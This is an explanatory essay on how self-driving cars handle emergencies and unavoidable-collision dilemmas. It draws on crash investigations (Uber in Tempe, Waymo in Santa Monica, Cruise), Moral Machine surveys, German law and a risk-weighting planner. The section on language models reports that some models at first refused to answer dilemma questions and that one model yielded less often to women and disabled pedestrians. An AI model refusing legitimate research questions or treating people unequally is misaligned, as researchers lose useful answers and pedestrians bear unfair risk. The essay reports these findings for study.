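Suppose a child appears 15 metres ahead of a car that takes 0.2 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. If the car's speed is $v$, its response time $\rho$, its braking $a$ and the distance $d$, it reaches the child at

$$v_{\text{impact}}=\sqrt{v^2-2a\,(d-v\rho)}$$

If the number under the root is negative, the car stops in time.

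At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), the car travels 2.7 metres before it starts to brake. It then has 12.3 metres left and hits the child at about 6 mph. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), it travels 3.6 metres before braking and hits her at about 28 mph. Driving 10 mph faster adds 22 mph to the impact speed and multiplies the impact energy by more than twenty.

The increase is so large because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A braking car also loses most of its speed in the last few metres before it stops, and the faster car collides before it reaches them.

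The same formula shows how much a quicker response would help:

| Response time | Impact from 20 mph | Impact from 30 mph | Impact from 40 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | stops | stops | 23 mph |
| 0.2 s | stops | 6 mph | 28 mph |
| 0.5 s | stops | 18 mph | 34 mph |
| 1.0 s | stops | 28 mph | 40 mph |
| 1.5 s | 17 mph | 30 mph | 40 mph |

Even if its computer could respond instantly, a car travelling at 40 mph would still hit the child at 23 mph, whereas a car travelling at 20 mph could take a full second to respond and stop just short of her. Improving the software's last-second decisions cannot make up for this difference in speed.

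Response time still matters a great deal at speeds in between. A car travelling at 30 mph hits the child at 6 mph if it responds in 0.2 seconds, and at 18 mph if it takes 0.5 seconds. A surprised human driver who takes 1.5 seconds hits the child before touching the brake.

The car could also swerve. At 40 mph it has 0.64 seconds left after responding. If its tyres used the same force to steer that they could have used to brake, it would move about 1.4 metres sideways in that time, just enough to clear a child in the middle of its path. This assumes the sideways force appears instantly, the child stands still and nobody is in the next lane. Steering that hard also leaves no grip for braking, so if the swerve fails, the car hits the child at full speed. At 30 mph the car could move almost three metres sideways, so driving at the lower speed also makes swerving easier.

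The whole emergency lasts less than a second at 40 mph and about 1.7 seconds at 30 mph, which leaves the car very little time to make a deliberate choice about whom to hit.

### A fast answer or an accurate one

Engineers could shorten the response time by letting the car brake on weaker evidence, but it would then brake for nothing more often.

Suppose the software examines ten frames a second, and in each frame there is a 1% chance that it detects a person who isn't there. A car that brakes hard after a single detection would brake falsely every ten seconds on average. If it waits for detections in three consecutive frames, and the errors are independent, false alarms fall to about one in 28 hours of driving. Waiting for the two extra frames delays braking by 0.2 seconds. In the 15-metre example, that delay raises the impact speed from 6 mph to 15 mph for the car that was travelling at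 30 mph.

At one false alarm per car every 28 hours, a fleet of 3,000 cars on the road would brake hard for no reason about a hundred times an hour, and the drivers behind would have to react. Waiting also helps less than this calculation implies, because real errors are not independent. Software that misreads a reflection in one frame will probably misread it in the next.

Cooper and Levy (2022), in *Fast or Accurate?*, argue that choices like this belong to public policy as well as engineering. They treat the car as a distributed system, a network of separate computers that must combine their information. One camera may have a pedestrian in view while another does not. Reconciling the two takes time, and the scene changes meanwhile. They borrow a comparison from a classic computer science paper about photographers who want a single picture of a sky full of migrating birds. Each can capture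 only part of the sky, and the photographs cannot all be taken at the same instant, so the birds move between shots.

Most systems can favour either speed or accuracy. A cash machine can be slow because the account balance has to be right, while a social network shows comments immediately and sometimes in the wrong order. A car needs both, and the right trade-off depends on where it is. Cooper and Levy suggest that a car that detects a distant figure on an empty country road may do better to take longer to check. On a busy city street, an extra half-second of checking could kill someone.

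Cooper and Levy argue for regulation because somebody has to set the balance between speed and accuracy in a car's decisions. If that balance stays hidden in the code, the manufacturer's engineers decide how much risk pedestrians bear, and nobody outside the company can debate it. American drug regulators demand extensive evidence before they approve a medicine, whereas NHTSA relies mainly on recalls after something has gone wrong. Cooper and Levy want computer scientists to build tools that measure the balance, so that regulators can set standards in advance and investigate crashes afterwards.

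They also worry that a company could blame an ordinary software bug on the unavoidable limits of sensing. Detailed records would help investigators tell the two apart, but recording everything uses computing power that the car needs for driving, so the trade-off also affects how much evidence investigators have.

The argument that this is a policy choice is convincing, because no calculation can determine how many needless emergency stops are worth one avoided injury. But the paper leaves open where regulators should set the balance. Regulators could start without new tools by asking each company how often its cars brake hard unnecessarily, and how much delay it accepts to keep that number down.

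A car can also reduce the trade-off by easing off the accelerator as soon as it has weak evidence of a person and braking hard only once it is more certain. A false alarm then delays the passenger by a second or two instead of throwing her against her seat belt.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The modified Volvo was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel who was supposed to supervise it.

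The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Time before impact | Speed | What the software concluded or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detects a "vehicle", not in the car's path |
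| 5.2 s | 45 mph | Lidar detects an unknown object, assumed to be stationary |
| 4.2 s | 45 mph | "Vehicle", assumed to be stationary |
| 3.9 s | 45 mph | "Vehicle", travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Alternates between "vehicle" and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | "Bicycle", assumed to be stationary |
| 2.5 s | 45 mph | "Bicycle", travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it |
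| 1.2 s | 43 mph | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | Delay ends; sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg with plenty of time to spare. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was moving steadily across the road. It relied instead on default assumptions that unknown objects stay still and that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane usually travel along it, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

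The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, which triggered a one-second pause that Uber called "action suppression". Uber had programmed this pause for whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt increase in braking. During the pause, the software checked that the danger was real and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. Uber told investigators that it was concerned about false alarms making the car brake or swerve violently.

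After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

The one-second pause mattered less than it first appears, because the software also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build. Braking could increase by no more than 5 m/s² every second, so reaching the maximum of 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds. Based on the speeds the NTSB recorded, a car that started braking at once but kept to both limits would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39.

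Without those limits, the car could have used that second to brake hard. Police estimated that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. Braking that hard after a 0.2-second delay would have slowed it to about 14 mph by the point of impact and given her more time to get clear.

The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber's system switched it off, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 of them, the car avoided her because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, so the real system might have done worse.

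The car could also have stopped in time with much gentler braking. When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 108 metres away along the car's path. Braking at 2 m/s², as a driver might for a red light, would have stopped the car in about 98 metres. A car can't do this for every unidentified object beside its lane, but this one spent more than four seconds repeatedly reclassifying something in the road. That uncertainty was a good reason to slow down, and Cooper and Levy point out that with no other cars around, slowing down would probably have been safe.

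In Cooper and Levy's account of the crash, the sensors kept disagreeing about whether a pedestrian was there until after the car had struck her. According to the NTSB, the software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that the car would hit her, though it never recognised her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's account supports Cooper and Levy's argument better than their own does, because it shows that Uber had explicitly decided to take an extra second to improve accuracy, and no regulator had reviewed that decision.

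The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They also blamed Uber's poor safety management. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and braked as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a collision.

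### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 am, a Waymo with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car queuing at a stop sign, then crossed quickly in front of it, from behind a large SUV. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

This collision was much closer to the 15-metre example than Herzberg's death was, because the child was hidden from the car until she emerged. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Based on its own model, Waymo said a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

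If the car and the modelled human both braked at 7 m/s², those figures mean the human started braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car. That is a believable advantage for a computer, but The Robot Report called the 14 mph figure difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

The comparison also doesn't assess the car's speed before the child appeared. Models such as NIEON start with the automated car's speed and position when the conflict begins, so they test only how well the car responds. Waymo likewise compared its car with a human "in this same situation". A careful parent driving past the same queue might have been going slower than 17 mph.

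If the car had been going 15 mph instead of 17 and had detected the girl at the same distance, the same braking would have stopped it before it reached her. Braking at a constant rate over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 reduces it by 253 (17² − 6²), and a car starting at 15 mph needs to lose only 225 (15²). This relies on Waymo's rounded figures, but the result holds for any response time and any strength of braking, as long as both are the same in the two cases.

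The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, so 17 mph was legal. But the car was about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph school zone, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in less than two seconds.

Federal investigators have concentrated on what the car did before the emergency. NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the collision, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the aim was to establish whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The investigation also covers how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, including their speed, and what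 the car did after the impact. The collision was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

The NTSB published its preliminary findings on 3 March, based partly on video from a school security camera and the car's own cameras. NHTSA had described the SUV as double-parked, but the footage showed it waiting in the queue. A line of stopped cars outside a school at half past eight strongly suggests that children may be getting out. The board had not yet determined a probable cause.

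NHTSA also asked Waymo how it maps school zones and sets the speed limit in them, how its cars detect groups of children, and which software decisions led to the collision. It was requesting disclosures close to those Cooper and Levy wanted, although only after a crash. The public copy of Waymo's reply contains the questions but not the answers, so the public still does not know how the company makes this choice, though regulators may.

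### When the car had time to wait

A fast response can also make things worse. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which hit her and stopped with her trapped underneath. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise, found in an analysis published in January 2024 that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over out of traffic would have been a reasonable response to a minor crash of that kind. A camera had captured the woman's legs, but the software was not tracking her.

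Here the car had all the time it needed. Before a collision, waiting for better information uses up braking distance. Once a car has stopped after hitting something, waiting another ten seconds in the lane does little harm compared with moving while somebody is underneath. The software should therefore have required much stronger evidence to move than to brake. It could also have asked a remote operator to look at the camera images before moving.

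Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed their software so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash.

### Should cars copy split-second human choices?

People are better than Cruise's software at realising that they should get out and look, but it is much less clear whether they make good moral choices in the last second before a crash.

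In 2017, Leon Sütfeld and colleagues used virtual reality to test how time pressure affects people's choices in unavoidable collisions. Participants in a simulated car had to choose which of two obstacles to hit, one in each lane. The obstacles were people, animals and objects, and participants had either four seconds or one second to choose. A simple model that gave each kind of obstacle a single value predicted most of the choices well, but people chose less consistently when they had only one second. Sütfeld and colleagues took this as an argument for leaving such decisions to algorithms, which do not become erratic under time pressure.

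Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether haste also changes what people prefer. In 2019 Sütfeld and a different group of colleagues compared six ways of presenting such dilemmas, which varied in realism, use of virtual reality and the time allowed. Participants made broadly similar choices in all six. In the same year, Darius-Aurel Frank and colleagues reported seven studies of dilemmas between a passenger and a pedestrian. When people had to decide intuitively, they were more willing to sacrifice the passenger. Participants also tended to protect the person whose perspective they had been asked to take. The results may differ because Frank's participants had to choose between someone inside the car and someone outside it, where perspective matters more.

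All these experiments make the choice easier than it would be on the road. The participants knew that a dilemma was coming, could see both options clearly, and knew that whichever they chose would happen. A real driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond to a surprise has no time left to weigh one life against another, so a swerve that later looks like a decision may have been a reflex.

Courts in Britain and the United States don't expect a driver who faces a sudden emergency through no fault of their own to show the judgement of someone with time to think. This rule excuses bad choices made under pressure, but it doesn't make them a good example. It also has little relevance to an engineer who has months to decide what the car should do.

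A driving network trained on recordings of human emergencies would therefore learn the drivers' late braking and inconsistent choices along with any moral sense they showed. Averaging many people's choices would remove some of the inconsistency, but the result would only describe what people do in a rush, which they might not approve of after thinking about it. Human drivers are still a useful minimum standard for how soon a car should brake, and a model of an attentive driver, such as Waymo's, is a better one.

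## Whom should the car protect when a collision cannot be avoided?

Engineers have months to decide what a car should do in a crash, so researchers have studied what the public would want them to choose. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) put the question to about 1,900 Americans in six online surveys. In the central scenario, a car is about to hit a group of pedestrians and can save them only by swerving and killing its passenger.

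In the first survey, 76% of the 182 participants thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in the second survey only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

People were less keen to own such a car. When they imagined riding in it with a relative, their median likelihood of buying it was 19 on a scale of 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. They also did not want the government to require the sacrifice. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying an automated vehicle was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

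People want everyone else's car to minimise deaths but their own to protect them, which Bonnefon and colleagues call a social dilemma. They warn that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths could lead to more deaths by putting buyers off. If human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and automated vehicles would halve that number, each day's delay in replacing human drivers would lead to about 55 more deaths. If the law would save another 20 lives a year, it would take nearly three years to make up for one day's delay.

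The answers about buying are weak evidence for such a delay. Participants earned 25 cents each for judging a product that nobody could yet buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues said that the gap might not last. The answers also don't cover robotaxi passengers, who ride in the car without buying it.

### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers and several colleagues launched a website called the Moral Machine in June 2016. It showed each user 13 unavoidable crashes in which the car would kill one of two groups of characters, depending on whether it stayed on course or swerved. The groups differed in up to nine ways, such as their number, age, sex and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The site drew most of its crashes from about 26 million possible combinations.

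When Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, published the results in 2018, they had 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They measured how much each feature mattered on average, whatever the other features were. For age, the measure is

$$\Delta P=P(\text{spared}\mid\text{young})-P(\text{spared}\mid\text{old})$$

The preference for saving the younger group was 0.49, which means that users saved that group about three times in four. The other two strong preferences were for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Users also tended to save women and people who were crossing legally, physically fit or of higher status. They had only weak preferences for saving pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course over swerving.

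These preferences varied in strength across the 130 countries that Awad and colleagues compared, which fell into three clusters. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a "Southern" one, made up of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. Users in countries with greater income inequality more strongly preferred saving high-status characters. A carmaker that programmed the world average into its cars would therefore go against what many people in some countries want, and in others would favor high-status people as the local class system does.

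Users chose to visit the site, so they do not represent their countries' populations. They also knew exactly who each character was and who would die. Awad and colleagues admit that this certainty is technologically unrealistic, but they needed it to keep the experiment manageable.

### Would people rather treat everyone equally?

The Moral Machine did not let users say that a feature should not count. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested whether this affected the results. It surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half were given only two options, such as saving men or saving women. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

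When respondents could choose only between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, but when they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

In their published reply, Awad and colleagues objected that the first two options used the word "kill", while the third described the car only as treating lives equally. They pointed out that the third option could just as accurately have been worded as to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". In a second study, Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell on several questions, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status.

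Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who set a slider for each preference and could leave it in the middle. Most put the sliders for gender, fitness and social status at or near the middle but still favoured the young. This evidence is useful, but each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left it.

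The two sides therefore agree more than the exchange suggests. Few people want a car to consider sex or social status, even if they favour women or doctors when choosing between two groups. Whether people want it to favour children depends on how researchers ask. In Bigman and Gray's studies, 77% and then 61% preferred to treat young and old equally. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) asked 102 people a similar question in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, and only 41% preferred equal treatment.

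Paulo and colleagues asked a different question because they thought "treat equally" was too vague to program. If the car must hit either a man or a woman, ignoring gender doesn't tell it which way to steer. They therefore offered three decision rules: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next. Averaged over dilemmas about age, gender and status, 76% of participants chose the impartial option when it was staying on course, compared with 67% when it was random choice and 61% when it was alternation.

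No single rule works in every case. In one example, a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, but can save either one by swerving left or right. A better policy would be to save as many people as possible and choose at random only among the options that do so.

Staying on course is also harder to define for a car than for a person. A frightened driver may freeze, but the car's planning software selects a new trajectory about ten times a second, and driving straight on is one of the options. Engineers would have to specify the default, for example braking as hard as possible within the lane. That default is close to what the duty-of-care principles of D'Amato and colleagues require, and it leaves all of the tyres' grip for braking.

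### Germany's rule against weighing personal features

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Under Rule 9, a car in an unavoidable accident must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition.

Germany put the core of these rules into law in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a car to have an accident-avoidance system that avoids and reduces harm. If every option would cause harm, the system must give human life the highest priority. If every option would endanger human lives, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

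The act therefore rejects the preference for the young shown by participants in the Moral Machine experiment. Awad and colleagues warned that a government that gives children no special status must explain why, and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. One explanation is that favouring children would make an older person's protection depend on who else was on the road. Another is that a camera can mistake a short adult for a child.

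Neither the commission nor the act fully settles whether a car should protect the larger number of people. Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another, but accepts that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground. Swerving into one bystander to save five people looks similar to shooting down the airliner. A general policy of reducing injuries is easier to defend, because it lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who the victims will be.

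Rule 9 also forbids people who create traffic risks from sacrificing those who are not involved. This rule seems to prohibit swerving onto the pavement to save the passengers, because they chose to travel in a heavy machine and the people on the pavement did not. The act contains no equivalent sentence.

### What language models choose

Researchers have also put these dilemmas to language models. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that some models refused to answer at first because their developers had trained them to avoid such questions. When models answer, they often favour staying on course. According to *OMIT the Action* (2026), Cheung and colleagues found in 2025 that language models have a stronger bias towards inaction than people do.

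In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a car can either drive on into a barrier, killing the four people inside, or swerve and kill four pedestrians crossing on a red light. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the barrier, reasoning that a car should not actively steer into people, even if they are breaking traffic law. Bonnefon and colleagues found little support for sacrificing a passenger to save only one pedestrian, but in their scenario the car had to swerve to save the pedestrian.

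Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on up to 10,000 dilemmas each. He calculated how strongly each model weighed the nine features and compared the results with the human averages:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(m_k-h_k)^2}$$

where $m_k$ is the effect of feature $k$ on the model's choices and $h_k$ is its effect on people's. The distance $D$ shrank as models grew, roughly in proportion to $S^{-0.10}$, where $S$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger was therefore about 21% closer to the human average. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially the small ones.

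Takemoto treats a shorter distance from the average human preferences as better moral judgment, but that average includes preferences that many people reject when asked directly. A model that ignored age, as German law requires, would have a distance of at least 0.49 even if it matched people on everything else. He found that larger models imitate Moral Machine users more closely, but this is a poor reason to let them decide who is harmed.

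None of the models in these tests is known to drive a car. Waymo uses a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, but only to give its driving software "hints" about unusual scenes. For example, it can suggest a different route when a vehicle is on fire ahead. Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness. For emergencies, such as someone appearing from behind a parked car, Waymo relies on a faster component that combines camera, lidar and radar data.

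Carmakers in China are giving language-based models a larger role. Li Auto has put a vision-language-action model in customers' cars, and Xiaomi has introduced one called ORION, according to *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures* (2026). These models produce driving plans without having to answer questions about whom to kill. If they could answer the Moral Machine's questions, their answers might not match how they drive.

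A more realistic danger is that these models treat people differently in ordinary traffic. American drivers yield less often to Black pedestrians, who wait about 32% longer to cross as a result. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026), Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models have similar biases. They had a vision-language model describe photographs of real streets, checked the descriptions by hand, and kept 3,157 in which a pedestrian wanted to cross. They then changed only the details about the pedestrian in each description.

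Qwen-3, a small open model, chose to stop for 92% of pedestrians whose sex was not mentioned, but for only 61% of women and 10% of people described as paralysed. The other models stopped almost every time, and most of the differences in GPT-4o's answers were not statistically significant. These were general-purpose models with no training in driving, so the figures do not show how any car on the road behaves. But a car decides whether to yield many times a day, so even a small bias would affect far more people than a rule for dilemmas would. The ban in section 1e covers only situations where lives are in danger whatever the car does, so it would not apply to most of these decisions.

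### Who should choose?

In 2014 the philosopher Jason Millar used a thought experiment called the tunnel problem to ask who should decide whom a self-driving car protects. A car carrying one passenger is about to enter a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls in its path. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill the passenger. Millar compared this to a decision about medical care at the end of life, which doctors may not make without consulting the patient. He argued that engineers likewise have no authority to decide for the passenger whether to die to save the child.

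In an online poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a research group, 64% of respondents said the car should hit the child. On who should make that decision, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and only 12% the designer or manufacturer.

The medical comparison only partly applies. A patient who refuses treatment risks her own life, but a passenger who tells the car to drive on is also deciding for the child. Her consent would justify a setting that sacrifices her, but not one that sacrifices somebody else.

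Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed in 2017 letting passengers choose whom the car protects, with an "ethical knob". The car gives priority to other people's lives at one end of the knob and to the passenger's at the other, and values them equally in the middle. Their argument rests partly on the law, which may excuse a driver who saves her own life in an emergency by killing a stranger. A manufacturer that programs the same choice in advance is in no danger and has no such excuse, so the knob returns the choice to the passenger, whose own life is at stake.

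But a passenger who sets the knob before a trip isn't in danger yet either. Like the manufacturer, she is deciding in advance, though she has a much stronger interest in the outcome.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in the same year for a single mandatory setting, because a free choice of settings could leave everyone worse off. Suppose that every dilemma involves one passenger and two pedestrians, and that a car owner is equally likely to be any of the three. The table gives her chance of dying in such a crash:

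| | Other cars protect their passengers | Other cars minimise deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Her car protects her | 2/3 | 0 |
| Her car minimises deaths | 1 | 1/3 |

An owner is safer if her own car protects her, whatever other owners choose. If all owners choose this, each has a two-thirds chance of dying. A law that made every car minimise deaths would reduce that chance to one-third. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice leads to a worse result for all.

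The argument assumes that people care only about their own survival and that they all face the same risks. Neither assumption is quite true. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, by Darius-Aurel Frank and colleagues, reports that most participants favoured sacrificing the passenger even when they took the passenger's perspective. Risks also differ, so someone who drives everywhere has less to gain from a mandatory setting than someone who can't afford a car. This difference strengthens the case for a common rule, because if individuals chose their own cars' settings, pedestrians would have none to choose.

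Manufacturers should not make the choice alone. In October 2016 a Mercedes-Benz manager, Christoph von Hugo, told a magazine that the company's future cars would save the people inside them. After a public outcry, Mercedes-Benz's parent company said that he had been misquoted and that neither programmers nor automated systems had the right to weigh human lives. But a carmaker sells to passengers and has no commercial relationship with pedestrians, so it has an incentive to protect passengers even if no manager says so, whereas legislators are answerable to both groups.

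### A planner that spreads risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner, developed at the Technical University of Munich, that accounts throughout a trip for how harm is divided among road users. It calculates the risk that each candidate trajectory creates for every road user and includes that risk in its cost function.

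Risk means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. For road user $i$ and trajectory $u$, the planner takes the highest value at any moment along the trajectory:

$$R_i(u)=\max_t\; p_i(u,t)\,H_i(u,t)$$

A neural network predicts where other people might go, which gives the probability $p$. The harm $H$ runs from 0 to 1 and rises with $\Delta v$, the sudden change in speed that a person or vehicle undergoes in the collision. For road user $A$ hit by road user $B$,

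$$\Delta v_A=\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}\,v_{\text{rel}}$$

where $m$ is mass and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is how fast the two are moving relative to each other, which depends on both speeds and on the angle between their directions. If a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h hits an 80 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 47 km/h and the car's by less than 3. A planner that considered only its passenger's risk would therefore hardly mind the collision.

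Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash data to convert $\Delta v$ into harm, based on the chance of a serious injury, with separate formulas for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The model leaves out age and sex. This fits the German rule but makes the model less accurate, since an older person is more likely to die from the same impact. But a more accurate model could produce unfair results. The engineer Noah Goodall and the philosopher Patrick Lin have pointed out that a car minimising expected harm would steer towards a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without, penalising the more careful rider.

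The planner applies five principles. The first is a maximum acceptable risk. If any trajectory stays below it and meets the other basic requirements, the car may not choose one that exceeds it. For example, the car stays behind a group of cyclists if overtaking them would be too dangerous. When no acceptable trajectory exists, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and considers only risk. The other four principles determine the risk cost:

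$$J_{Risk}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

- $J_B$ is the average risk to everyone involved.
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between any two people, so it is zero when all face the same risk.
- $J_M$ is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power that reduces its influence.
- $J_R$ is a discount for people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

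The weights $w$ determine how much each principle counts. Suppose a car can pass a cyclist closely or move out towards oncoming traffic. The table gives the expected number of serious injuries in ten million such passes, and adds the first two costs with equal weights:

| Path | Cyclists | Passengers | Average | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
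| Further out | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

A planner that minimised total risk would pass closely, because that causes six injuries instead of seven. The equality term makes it move out, which adds one injury but shares the danger more equally.

Equality can also lead the planner to endanger one person without helping anyone else. If two paths both put the cyclist's risk at 3, but one leaves the passenger's at 0 and the other raises it to 3, the sums with equal weights are 4.5 and 3, so the planner would choose the second path. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. It arises here because, with equal weights, raising the risk of whoever is safest lowers the sum. To prevent this, the equality weight would have to be no more than half of $w_B$. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests, although only as an example.

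They say that the responsibility discount can never make the car seek to harm the responsible person, but in their formula $J_B$ divides the total risk by the number of people and $J_R$ does not. With two people, if one person's responsibility is above one half, increasing that person's risk would lower the combined value of these two terms. Dividing both by the number of people would fix this.

It would still be hard to say who is responsible. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that someone who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing an attacker. German law does not hold children under ten liable for accidents with cars, so a fair discount based on responsibility would have to consider age. But the car must ignore age when lives are at stake.

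They compared the ethical planner with two others in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. A "selfish" planner considered only the risk to its own car, and a standard one ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner put pedestrians and cyclists in much less danger than the selfish one did, while the risk to its own car was similar or slightly higher.

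The simulated crashes gave weaker support. Total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, perhaps because there were too few crashes to reveal a difference. The first result also relies on the planner's own estimate of risk, which is the quantity the planner was designed to reduce. The tests left out the responsibility principle because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

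The code is public, and other researchers have built on it. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) describes a version intended to predict other road users' movements more accurately. Better predictions would make the probability estimates more accurate, but they wouldn't determine what the weights should be. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a future social consensus.

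### Do the dilemmas matter?

Many researchers think that unavoidable-collision dilemmas have received far too much attention. In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued that such dilemmas are very unlikely, because the car must have too little control to avoid a crash but enough to choose its victim. At 40 mph, the emergency may last less than a second. Neither the Uber car in Tempe nor the Waymo car in Santa Monica faced such a choice, since each had only one person in its path.

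Awad and colleagues reply that people need to agree on a rule however rare the cases are. With millions of cars on the road, a dilemma will eventually happen, and the software will do something even if nobody has thought about it. This is true, but it only shows that cars need some rule, and a rule such as braking hard in the lane doesn't require a worldwide survey.

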